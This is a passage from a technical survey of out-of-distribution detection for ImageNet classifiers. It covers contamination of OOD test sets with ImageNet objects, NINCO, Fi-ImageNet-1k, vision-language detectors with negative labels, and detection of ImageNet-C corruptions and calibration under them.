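The near-OOD average rises from 82.4% to 94.7% AUROC and the far-OOD average from 92.3% to 97.6%, so better classifiers have greatly improved near-OOD detection, whereas better scores had barely improved it. The figures slightly overstate both networks' performance, because each is the result for the best of 21 scores, chosen using the test images. They also use a slightly different set of ID images from OpenOOD's, so they aren't directly comparable with the older tables. EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, so its training data included some of the "new" classes.

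In the table, EVA02-L does worse on Textures than on NINCO by both measures, which is odd because Textures is officially far-OOD and NINCO near-OOD.

### ImageNet objects in the test sets

The likely reason is that many of the Textures photographs show ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets and looked for anything belonging to the 1,000 classes, leaving unclear cases out of the count. Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran EVA02-L on the full sets and on the images that had passed this inspection:

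| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, inspected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Some of this contamination is visible from the labels. Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet-1K has one for hay, while SSB-hard has rainbow lorikeets and ImageNet-1K has lorikeets. The rest comes from photographs that happen to include something from an ImageNet-1K class. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and some of the "striped" textures are zebras.

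One photograph shows how this penalises a better classifier. It is labelled flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet-1K class, but there are oranges in the background, and orange is a class. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave it to a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, both with an MSP threshold of 38%. The transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above the threshold, which counted as a false positive. The ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so this counted as a successful detection.

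Contamination also hides differences between scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On the original sample, more than 85% of a strong detector's supposed false positives contained ImageNet objects.

Contaminated images can also make a detector look better than it is. As with Fashion-MNIST's T-shirts and sandals, a detector that treated contaminated images like any other ImageNet photographs could not get its FPR@95 on SSB-hard below about 40%. EVA02-L reached 33.1%. Its FPR@95 on the inspected images was 24.0%, which implies that it accepted only about 46% of the contaminated ones. This estimate is rough because the best score was ViM on the full set and energy on the inspected images. Part of EVA02-L's good result therefore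 came from flagging pictures that do contain ImageNet objects. Its pretraining may have contributed, since ImageNet-21K treats the rainbow lorikeet as a separate class.

SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average, so this weakens any claim based on that average alone. The inspected images are a better guide, but only 208 of them come from SSB-hard, so the 24.0% has a margin of error of about six points either way. On the inspected Textures images, FPR@95 is 9.7%, lower than NINCO's 16.9%, as expected for a far-OOD set.

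### How NINCO avoids the problem

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires a person to look at every image, because software that could do the filtering would already solve the detection problem. They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by hand, taking 35 of its 64 classes from Species and the rest from the web and from collections of food, scenes and household objects.

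The researchers first decided whether each class was really new. They rejected Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's class is labelled not only *Pongo pygmaeus*, the name of the Bornean species, but also "orangutan", which covers both. They accepted northern elephant seals, which differ enough from sea lions (among other things, they lack external ears). The researchers then examined every photograph themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions beside it to remind them of the 1,000 classes. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, any doubtful case, and any image that didn't show the new class at all, such as the many photographs of footprints and remains in wildlife collections.

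The 64 classes make it possible to see where a detector fails. In the 2023 evaluation, the best combination was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, but it still accepted most images of these classes:

| New class | Wrongly accepted | ImageNet class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
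| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

This detector's average over the whole set would not help an operator who needs to detect fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class.

### Difficulty depends on the classifier

ImageNet-O's difficult photographs were selected partly using the mistakes of a ResNet-50. When Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on the set in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, the ResNet-50 came last, as one would expect. Comparing a new network with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O therefore exaggerates the improvement.

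Galil and colleagues instead grade difficulty separately for each classifier:

1. Take the ImageNet-21K classes and remove those that duplicate an ImageNet-1K class, contain one, fall within one, or usually appear in the same picture (such as pool table and pool ball).
2. For each remaining class, measure the classifier's average confidence on 150 images, and keep 50 others for testing.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
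4. Take 11 of these groups, evenly spaced from the lowest confidence to the highest, as difficulty levels 0 to 10.

If a classifier's average confidence were 20% on giraffes and 85% on viceroy butterflies, the viceroys would belong to a harder level. The 50 test images played no part in the sorting, so a high level means the whole class is difficult, not just a few chosen photographs. A hospital could look at level 10, while a game maker might care only about level 5.

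For all 525 classifiers, detection became worse as the level rose and was close to chance at level 10. Level 10 is hard by design, since it consists of the classes about which the classifier is most wrongly confident. Contamination probably makes detection look worse than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 38.2% of their sample from this benchmark, despite the filtering. Classifiers tend to be confident about such images, so the hardest levels should contain more than their share of them. Because the levels are graded separately for each classifier, two networks are also tested on different photographs, a drawback that failure detection shares.

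### New classes inside ImageNet itself

All these collections come from outside ImageNet-1K, so a detector might respond to differences in how people gathered the photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using mislabelled photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show new classes.

They could do so because Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had relabelled all 50,000 images. Seven trained annotators, none of them experts in the finer animal classes, labelled the images with suggestions from several AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images showed more than one ImageNet class, and that 3.8% showed none. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of the error rate of about 6%, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports about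 20%.

An image without an ImageNet label is not necessarily an image of a new class, since the annotators may have missed something or given up. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore re-examined 2,597 such images. (The 3.8% corresponds to 1,886 images. Volkov and colleagues were still checking their labels, which may explain the difference.) For each image, the annotators had:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which could choose an ImageNet class or name something else;
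- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the classes that people had often confused with the original label.

Two annotators judged every image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three came to agree. An image counted as a new class only if it showed something the annotators could name that was outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and contained no object from those classes. One photograph that passed, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

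| Status after the relabelling | Images | New class | ImageNet object found | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 certified images form Fi-ImageNet-1k and cover 522 classes. The annotators marked 358 of the images as fine-grained, meaning the object is closely related to what the original label describes, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The other 297 images include a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

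The ID set therefore contains images that a detector should flag, such as the tayra, but the usual test counts flagging them as a false alarm. The 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, but FPR@95 depends on the 5% of ID images with the lowest scores. An ideal detector would put all 655 among those 2,500 images, where they would make up about a quarter. Its AUROC on a clean OOD set would be about 99.3% instead of 100%, so differences between detectors that score above 99% may reflect errors in ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the 655 images and the 980 ambiguous ones from their ID set, leaving 48,365.

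The other wrong labels do less harm here than in failure detection. A terrier labeled with the wrong breed still belongs to an ImageNet class, so a new-class detector should accept it. Failure detection uses the label to check whether the classifier was right, so a wrong label can cause a correct prediction to be counted as an error, or an error as correct.

### Why supervised detectors struggle with it

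At the usual 95% threshold, every supervised detector accepted most of Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined 30 classifiers with 21 scores, and the lowest share of images accepted (FPR@95) was 64.4%. It came from DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on unlabelled images, with a single layer trained on top to recognise the ImageNet classes. EVA02-L accepted 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, and ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%.

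The small number of images can't explain this, because with 655 images the margin of error is just under four points either way. That margin does leave the order of the best few detectors uncertain.

A more plausible explanation is the way the images were selected. The people who built ImageNet had already mistaken each one for a member of one of the 1,000 classes. The training photographs went through similar checks and probably contain similar mistakes. If a classifier was trained on tayras labelled as weasels, it may be confident that another tayra is a weasel partly because it learned those labels correctly. But this can't be the full explanation, because models that never trained on ImageNet's labels also do badly.

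### Detectors that use words

Those models are vision-language models such as CLIP. An image encoder turns an image into a vector $h$, and a text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a weasel" into a vector $t$. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify an image, the model compares its vector with those of all 1,000 class names and chooses the closest. Such a model is called a zero-shot classifier because it needs no ImageNet training images.

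The simplest detector of this kind, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), applies MSP to the similarities between the image and the class names. Liang and colleagues also apply LogitGap to CLIP, using only the largest logits because the logits of unrelated classes mostly add noise. Neither score is likely to flag a tayra as a new class if "weasel" is the closest class name.

NegLabel gives the model other words to choose from. It adds $M$ "negative" labels that are not ImageNet classes, and scores the image by the share of its total similarity that goes to the ImageNet names:

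$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} e^{\cos(h, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} e^{\cos(h, t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, \hat t_m)/\tau}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector of an ImageNet name, $\hat t_m$ is that of a negative label, and $\tau$ is a temperature, usually 0.01. Suppose that a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.28 to "weasel" and 0.25 to one other ImageNet name, with the rest too low to affect the score noticeably. MCM gives the photograph a score of 95%, so it appears to belong to an ImageNet class. If "tayra" is among the negative labels, with a similarity of 0.30, its term is $e^2$, or 7.4, times as large as the one for "weasel", and the NegLabel score is 12%.

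The score then depends on the choice of words. If "tayra" is missing and the list contains 5,000 unrelated words with similarities of 0.15, the score stays at 99%. If the 5,000 words have similarities of 0.20, each is still a poor match, but together they would reduce the score of a genuine weasel to 38%. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, found real cases of this second problem. They also found a simpler problem, in which a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops".

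Xu and colleagues trace such errors to NegLabel's choice of words that are far from the ImageNet *names*, even though its score compares words with *images*. Their method, InterNeg, averages the image vectors of each class and keeps a word only if it is farther from every average than that class's own name is. During testing, it also turns images that it confidently flags as out-of-distribution into more negative labels. They report a gain of 5.5 percentage points in AUROC on near-OOD images. Their other main benchmark still includes Places, the most contaminated set in the 2023 inspection.

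Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several vocabularies on Fi-ImageNet-1k, using eight vision-language models:

| Negative labels | FPR@95, average of eight models | FPR@95, best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet, a lexical database | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 categories suggested by a language model (the EOE method) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 lookalikes for each ImageNet class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
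| WordNet words and lookalikes together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The correct names of the 522 new classes | 13.8% | 6.0% |

With lookalikes, the best vision-language model did better than any supervised detector, but this advantage doesn't hold on every set. On the iNaturalist plants, the average FPR@95 was 1.2% with the WordNet vocabulary and 40.4% with the lookalikes. On NINCO, combining the two gave 40.7%, which was better than either alone but still far worse than EVA02-L's 16.9%. Earlier results for vision-language detectors were also mixed. Galil and colleagues found that the best CLIP model beat 96% of the other networks, though its strength was mainly at the easier levels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was not competitive on NINCO.

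The detector in the last row of the table can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which new classes will appear. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from its result that the models' image vectors already hold enough information and that the missing part is the vocabulary. This is mostly convincing, but the selection of images may have favoured this result. The annotators kept only objects they could name, partly with the help of GPT-5.4's descriptions, so objects that neither people nor models could identify are absent. GPT-5.4 also wrote the list of lookalikes, which may give that list an advantage over WordNet.

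### Images that people can't classify either

One objection to these difficult sets is that some of the images are hard for people too. Few people could tell a Galápagos fur seal from a sea lion in a photograph, so it seems unfair to count it as an error when a detector accepts the fur seal. Galil and colleagues give the example of viceroy and monarch butterflies, which look so alike that biologists think the resemblance evolved. Every classifier in their study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. They also mention cue balls and ping-pong balls, which differ mainly in how they are used.

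In the relabelling of ImageNet, a second team found an ImageNet object in 197 of the 474 images that trained annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class. Even with a reverse image search and GPT-5.4, that team could not settle 980 of its 2,597 images. If people with that much help remain unsure, some labels in less carefully checked sets must be close to arbitrary.

A label can be reliable even when most people couldn't guess it from the picture. NINCO's animal labels come largely from naturalists, and its builders discarded doubtful images. The pictures also often contain the information needed to tell similar classes apart. Viceroys, for example, have a black line across the hindwing that monarchs lack. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, recognised 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and mistook only 6% for sea lions. Other pairs,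 such as doughnuts and bagels, are ones most people can tell apart without expert help.

The objection therefore does little to excuse low scores in general, but it does justify separating close relatives of the known classes from other new classes. A wildlife survey may need to distinguish the viceroy from the monarch, while a photo-sorting program can safely confuse them. Galil and colleagues' code lets the tester leave such pairs out. Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k suggest that most of the difficulty would remain without them. With MCM, the eight vision-language models accepted an average of 83.1% of the fine-grained images and 75.6% of the others. Some of the remaining distinctions need no expertise, such as telling a cloudy sky from wool.

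## Testing with ImageNet-C corruptions

ImageNet-C tests whether a detector flags corrupted photographs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas photographs of new classes test whether it flags unfamiliar objects. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the dataset to measure how well classifiers withstand corruption. Researchers later used it to test detectors, which are scored on flagging the corrupted images rather than classifying them correctly.

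### How the images are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich took ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, kept their labels, and wrote programs that imitate 15 types of damage in four families:

| Family | Types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Poor light, random variation in the light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Bad focus, patterned windows, a moving camera |
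| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, enlarged small images, compression |

Each corruption type has five severities, from barely visible to so strong that the object is hard to recognise. Some types vary at random within a severity. For example, every photograph gets its own fog cloud.

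All ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image from the Gaussian noise set also has slight compression damage. At low severities, a detector might respond to this compression instead of the noise. To check, a tester can crop the clean photographs to 224 × 224, save them with the same compression and see whether the detector still accepts them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 types, because it would make a classifier look more robust than it is. They provide four extra types for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation. Anyone tuning a detector can use these too, for example to set the activation cap in ReAct.

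### Mean corruption error

The original measure counts classification errors. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 types. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, adjusts for some types being harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides objects more than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any other baseline would work.

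Here is the calculation for fog, with invented error rates:

| Classifier | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 30% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 240% |
| AlexNet | 62% | 72% | 82% | 90% | 94% | 400% |

The corruption error is 240/400, or 60%, so the new classifier makes 60% as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet does. Its actual error rate in fog averages 48%.

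A classifier can get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean photographs, so the relative version subtracts each classifier's clean error rate from each of its error terms before dividing. If the clean error rates are 24% for the new classifier and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (240 − 5 × 24)/(400 − 5 × 44) = 120/180, or 67%.

ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. But relative mCE favors weak classifiers. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean photographs, so its error rate can rise by at most 56.5 points, compared with 76.1 for ResNet-50. A classifier that guessed at random would have a relative mCE of zero.

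*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error alongside the mCE and notes that researchers have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines. The plain average is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on which AlexNet figures a paper used. Neither number measures detection, so two detectors attached to the same classifier have the same mCE even if one flags every damaged image and the other flags none.

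### A robust classifier can make detection harder

Suppose two classifiers each label 80% of clean photographs correctly. The steady one computes the same features and logits for a damaged photograph as for the original. The fragile one's highest class probability is lower for every damaged photograph than for any clean one.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged | AUROC of MSP for detecting damage |
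|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Fragile | 80% | 20% | 100% |

A classifier whose final features and logits stay the same when images are corrupted does better on a robustness test than a fragile one, but worse on a shift-detection test. Any score based on those features or logits is identical for clean and corrupted images, so it can't separate them better than chance. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the detector is meant to detect.

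Real networks are less extreme, but BROAD, the benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, shows the same tension. It uses four corruptions at severity 5 and two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which label 74.2% and 85.3% of clean photographs correctly:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 AUROC, MSP | ViT accuracy | ViT AUROC, MSP | ViT AUROC, all-layer Mahalanobis |
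|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.68% | 94.88% | 42.85% | 85.71% | 99.99% |
| Defocus blur | 15.04% | 94.05% | 42.09% | 88.83% | 99.74% |
| Snow | 15.58% | 87.57% | 56.82% | 77.11% | 96.14% |
| Brightness | 55.64% | 70.32% | 76.12% | 62.82% | 86.31% |

The ViT is more robust to all four corruptions, and MSP detects each of them less well on it. Brightness reduces accuracy the least and is also the hardest to detect.

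The last column shows all-layer Mahalanobis, which averages the distances measured at every layer instead of using only the final features. It detects corruption far better than MSP on the same robust classifier. The ViT's earlier layers evidently still reflect corruption that has little effect on its final answer, so a classifier can be robust and still support a good corruption detector.

### BROAD's results across five kinds of shift

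BROAD also tests new classes (iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O), adversarial attacks, computer-generated images and photographs with several labels. For the last group, Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose 2,000 pictures from the COCO collection that prominently show at least two ImageNet classes. These are AUROC figures for detecting any shift:

| Score | Network | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corruptions | Several labels |
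|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet-50 | 67.25% | 61.17% | 55.59% | 86.71% | 67.52% |
| MSP | ViT | 90.56% | 58.45% | 64.78% | 78.62% | 71.93% |
| Energy | ResNet-50 | 73.80% | 59.59% | 57.72% | 91.14% | 61.55% |
| Energy | ViT | 95.52% | 59.72% | 65.91% | 83.83% | 71.27% |
| ViM | ResNet-50 | 81.55% | 62.91% | 53.26% | 87.00% | 49.01% |
| ViM | ViT | 95.76% | 56.85% | 61.01% | 79.79% | 68.45% |
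| Mahalanobis, last layer | ResNet-50 | 72.32% | 68.91% | 55.41% | 75.24% | 38.92% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | ViT | 97.38% | 74.75% | 68.98% | 83.29% | 63.41% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | ResNet-50 | 72.66% | 71.49% | 60.89% | 89.42% | 30.01% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | ViT | 89.17% | 85.64% | 72.45% | 95.55% | 26.06% |

On the ResNet-50, MSP scores much higher on average for corruptions than for new classes, entirely because of ImageNet-O, whose photographs were selected using a ResNet-50's mistakes. MSP scores 28.55% on ImageNet-O, against 88.34% on iNaturalist and 84.85% on OpenImage-O. The latter two average 86.6%, almost the same as for corruptions.

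All-layer Mahalanobis, the best score for corruptions on the ViT, gets 26.06% on pictures of two objects, so it usually rates them as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Reversing its sign would raise that result to 73.94% but lower the result for corruptions to 4.45%. The source of the pictures explains little of the low result, since a control set of COCO pictures with only one of the classes scores 46.66%, close to chance.

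Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors are reliable only for the kinds of shift they were designed for. They combine several detectors by treating their scores for each image as a list of numbers and fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the lists from correctly classified clean photographs. The combined detector flags an image if its list is unusual, even if no single number is. On the ViT, this raises the average over the five kinds of shift from 77.56%, for the best single score, to 84.42%. It takes about 11.5 times as long as running the classifier alone, but a version built from five scores that are quick to compute reaches 82.65% with only 25% extra time.

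### Detecting damage or detecting errors

In the figures so far, every corrupted image counts as one to flag. MSP does much better in BROAD's second scenario, error detection, where the task is to separate misclassified corrupted images from correctly classified clean ones. Its average for the four corruptions rises from 86.71% to 95.93% on the ResNet-50 and from 78.62% to 95.75% on the ViT.

Much of this improvement comes from removing the difficult images. The second scenario leaves out brightened photographs that the classifier still labels correctly, which tend to have high confidence, and clean photographs that it misclassifies, which tend to have low confidence. For brightness on the ResNet-50, it excludes more than half of the corrupted images, and the AUROC rises from 70.32% to 92.76%. For Gaussian noise, it excludes under 6%, and the AUROC rises by only three points.

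In this scenario, a detector can score 100% by detecting corruption alone, because all the images in one group are corrupted and all those in the other are clean. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the detector can recognise errors. All-layer Mahalanobis on the ViT scores 99.10% here, but only 54.93% at separating wrong predictions from correct ones on clean images, which is little better than chance. MSP scores 89.16% on that task.

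Guille-Escuret and colleagues observe that detectors rank similarly in the two scenarios, and suggest that it may not be necessary to trade one aim for the other. That conclusion is too optimistic, since a detector can do well in both scenarios in the same way. A fairer test of error detection would compare right and wrong answers within one corruption at one severity, so that a detector could not succeed by detecting damage alone.

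### Why one average is not enough

Suppose a detector's AUROC at the five severities of fog is 52%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 98%, which averages 75%. A detector that scores 75% at every severity has the same average. The first would detect thick fog well but be useless for light mist, while the second would be mediocre at both. Pooling the images from all five severities before computing the AUROC doesn't reveal this difference, because the result is still exactly 75% if each severity has the same number of images and is compared with the same clean photographs.

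The same severity level also affects accuracy differently across corruption types. At severity 5, the ResNet-50's accuracy is 5.68% with Gaussian noise and 55.64% with brightness. A table with a row for each type and a column for each severity avoids treating these two cases as equivalent. It should list the classifier's accuracy beside the AUROC, because failing to detect a faint blur may not matter if the blur causes no classification errors.

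Averaging over corruption types can also hide failures. BROAD includes a Mahalanobis score computed only from the network's first block of layers. On the ViT, its average over the four corruptions is 31.47%, but it gets 62.54% on noise, 40.95% on blur, 15.39% on brightness and 7.00% on snow. The snow result means that it almost always rates a snowy photograph as more typical than a clean one. Snow and brightness may wash out detail and leave simpler images, like the house numbers to which the generative models gave higher scores. Kozyra and Reinert also found large differences between types on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C.

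### Clean and corrupted copies of one photograph

ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images are corrupted versions of only 50,000 photographs. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the clean and shifted sets consist of the same images. A photograph of a badly lit, half-hidden dog will probably get a low score before and after corruption, so the two scores are not independent.

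This has three consequences for a test. The first is that AUROC can be lower than the share of corrupted copies that score below their own originals. Suppose three photographs have clean scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their corrupted copies score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Every copy scores lower than its original, so comparing them pair by pair would give 100%. AUROC compares every clean image with every corrupted one, and the clean image scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, which gives 67%. The lower figure is more realistic, because a detector in use doesn't have the undamaged original to compare against.

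The number of images also overstates the amount of evidence. If $n$ photographs each appear in $m$ versions, and the scores of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, their average score is about as precise as one from

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. A tester who uses 200 photographs in all 75 versions has 15,000 images. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 650. To estimate a margin of error, the tester should resample whole photographs, each with all its versions, and not single images.

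All versions of a photograph should be on the same side of any split between tuning and testing. Otherwise, a detector with adjustable parts could be tuned on a photograph with fog and tested on the same photograph with snow. A simple way to get independent clean and corrupted groups is to use only the clean versions of half the test photographs and only corrupted versions of the other half.

### Confidence as the damage gets worse

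MSP can detect corruption only if the classifier becomes less confident. A well-calibrated classifier would, because its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ images into groups $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

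If 60 images have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, and 40 others have a confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 40%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

In the classic study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty with a ResNet-50 on 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration got worse as severity increased. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the softmax temperature to fit clean validation images, gave a low ECE for mild corruption but a much higher one for severe corruption. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks were the most robust. Their size alone didn't seem to be the reason, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy corruption. On CIFAR-10, ensembles of five networks gave most of the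 benefit.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared ResNet, ViT and Swin with the more recent ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on 19 types of corruption (the usual 15 and the four extra ones). The older networks became more overconfident as severity rose, as in 2019. The recent ones were underconfident on clean photographs, and their ECE fell as severity rose. ConvNeXt, for example, had a clean accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094.

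Confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network. In the recent ones this partly cancelled the initial underconfidence, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that they are good at detecting damage. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean photographs, then 60% and 57% in fog. The gap shrinks from nine points to three because accuracy falls by 26 points and confidence by only 20.

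Correcting underconfidence on clean photographs can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. A confidence threshold calibrated on clean images with Hekler and colleagues' methods would correspond to a different accuracy in heavy fog.

### Detectors built to notice damage

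In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) ran 14 existing OOD detectors on ImageNet-C with a ViT. Most had an AUROC of about 74% to 76%. GEN, which uses the softmax probabilities, did best at 79.65%, while ASH scored 50.07%, about chance. Recalibrating MSP with temperature scaling raised its AUROC only from 74.73% to 75.23%. Methods from industrial inspection that model the network's features did better, with PaDiM reaching 85.57%.

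Most of these detectors were designed to detect new classes, but a few recent ones target image damage. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to reconstruct and generate patches of ImageNet photographs, and a second to distinguish real patches from these imitations. The imitations lack fine detail, as blurred photographs do, so the second network learns to detect such flaws. At test time, it receives a batch of patches from a single image, and the batch's statistics help it detect damage.

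Caetano and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5% for DisCoPatch on ImageNet-C. Gabetni and colleagues measured 77.70%, only slightly more than for ordinary OOD detectors. The 18-point difference is far too large to be chance, so anyone choosing DisCoPatch because of the first figure should repeat the test with their own images and preparation. Gabetni and colleagues also call the method supervised because it learns from both positive and negative examples, while Caetano and colleagues call it unsupervised because it generates the negative examples itself.

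Gabetni and colleagues' own method, S-PUNA, needs some clean photographs and a larger unlabelled collection that mixes clean and shifted ones. It works as follows:

1. Take each image's features from the sixth block of the ViT, halfway through the network, where clean and shifted images separate best.
2. Find the unlabelled images closest to the known clean ones and those farthest away, and use them as the first members of a "clean" group and a "shifted" group.
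3. Repeatedly add to each group the images that lie much closer to it than to the other.
4. Stop when the features of the shifted group no longer become more varied, which suggests that clean images have started to slip in.
5. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Given 1,000 photographs known to be clean and 14,000 unlabelled ones, half of them corrupted, S-PUNA scored 99.67% on ImageNet-C. Dist-PU, an earlier method of the same type, scored slightly higher, at 99.81%, so S-PUNA's advantage comes from other datasets. When only 5% of the unlabelled images had shifted, which is closer to what an operator might face, S-PUNA's average over four datasets fell from 98.20% to 91.61%, and Dist-PU's fell from 90.59% to 71.04%.

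Both methods scored above 99% after learning from unlabelled examples of the same corruptions used in the test. Without those examples they would do much worse. After training on ImageNet-C, S-PUNA scored 71.18% on the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R, 62.79% on newly collected photographs of the same classes and 56.80% on generated images. After training on one of those sets instead, it scored between 68% and 73% on ImageNet-C. Training on corruptions prepares a method poorly for shift in general, just as training on SVHN prepares it poorly for new classes. The random split also put different versions of the same photographs into training and testing, which may have helped a little.

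### Damage that is no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C is also harder to use with classifiers trained on web images, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such models. They easily found similar images in LAION-400M, a large web collection. On a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own new distortions were about 70 away. High accuracy on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen similar corruptions before.

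A blurred photograph still differs from ImageNet's clean ones, so shift detection remains well defined. But if the classifier has learned from millions of blurred photographs, there is less reason to expect a low confidence score. A good result would then depend on the traces that blur leaves in the classifier's earlier layers.

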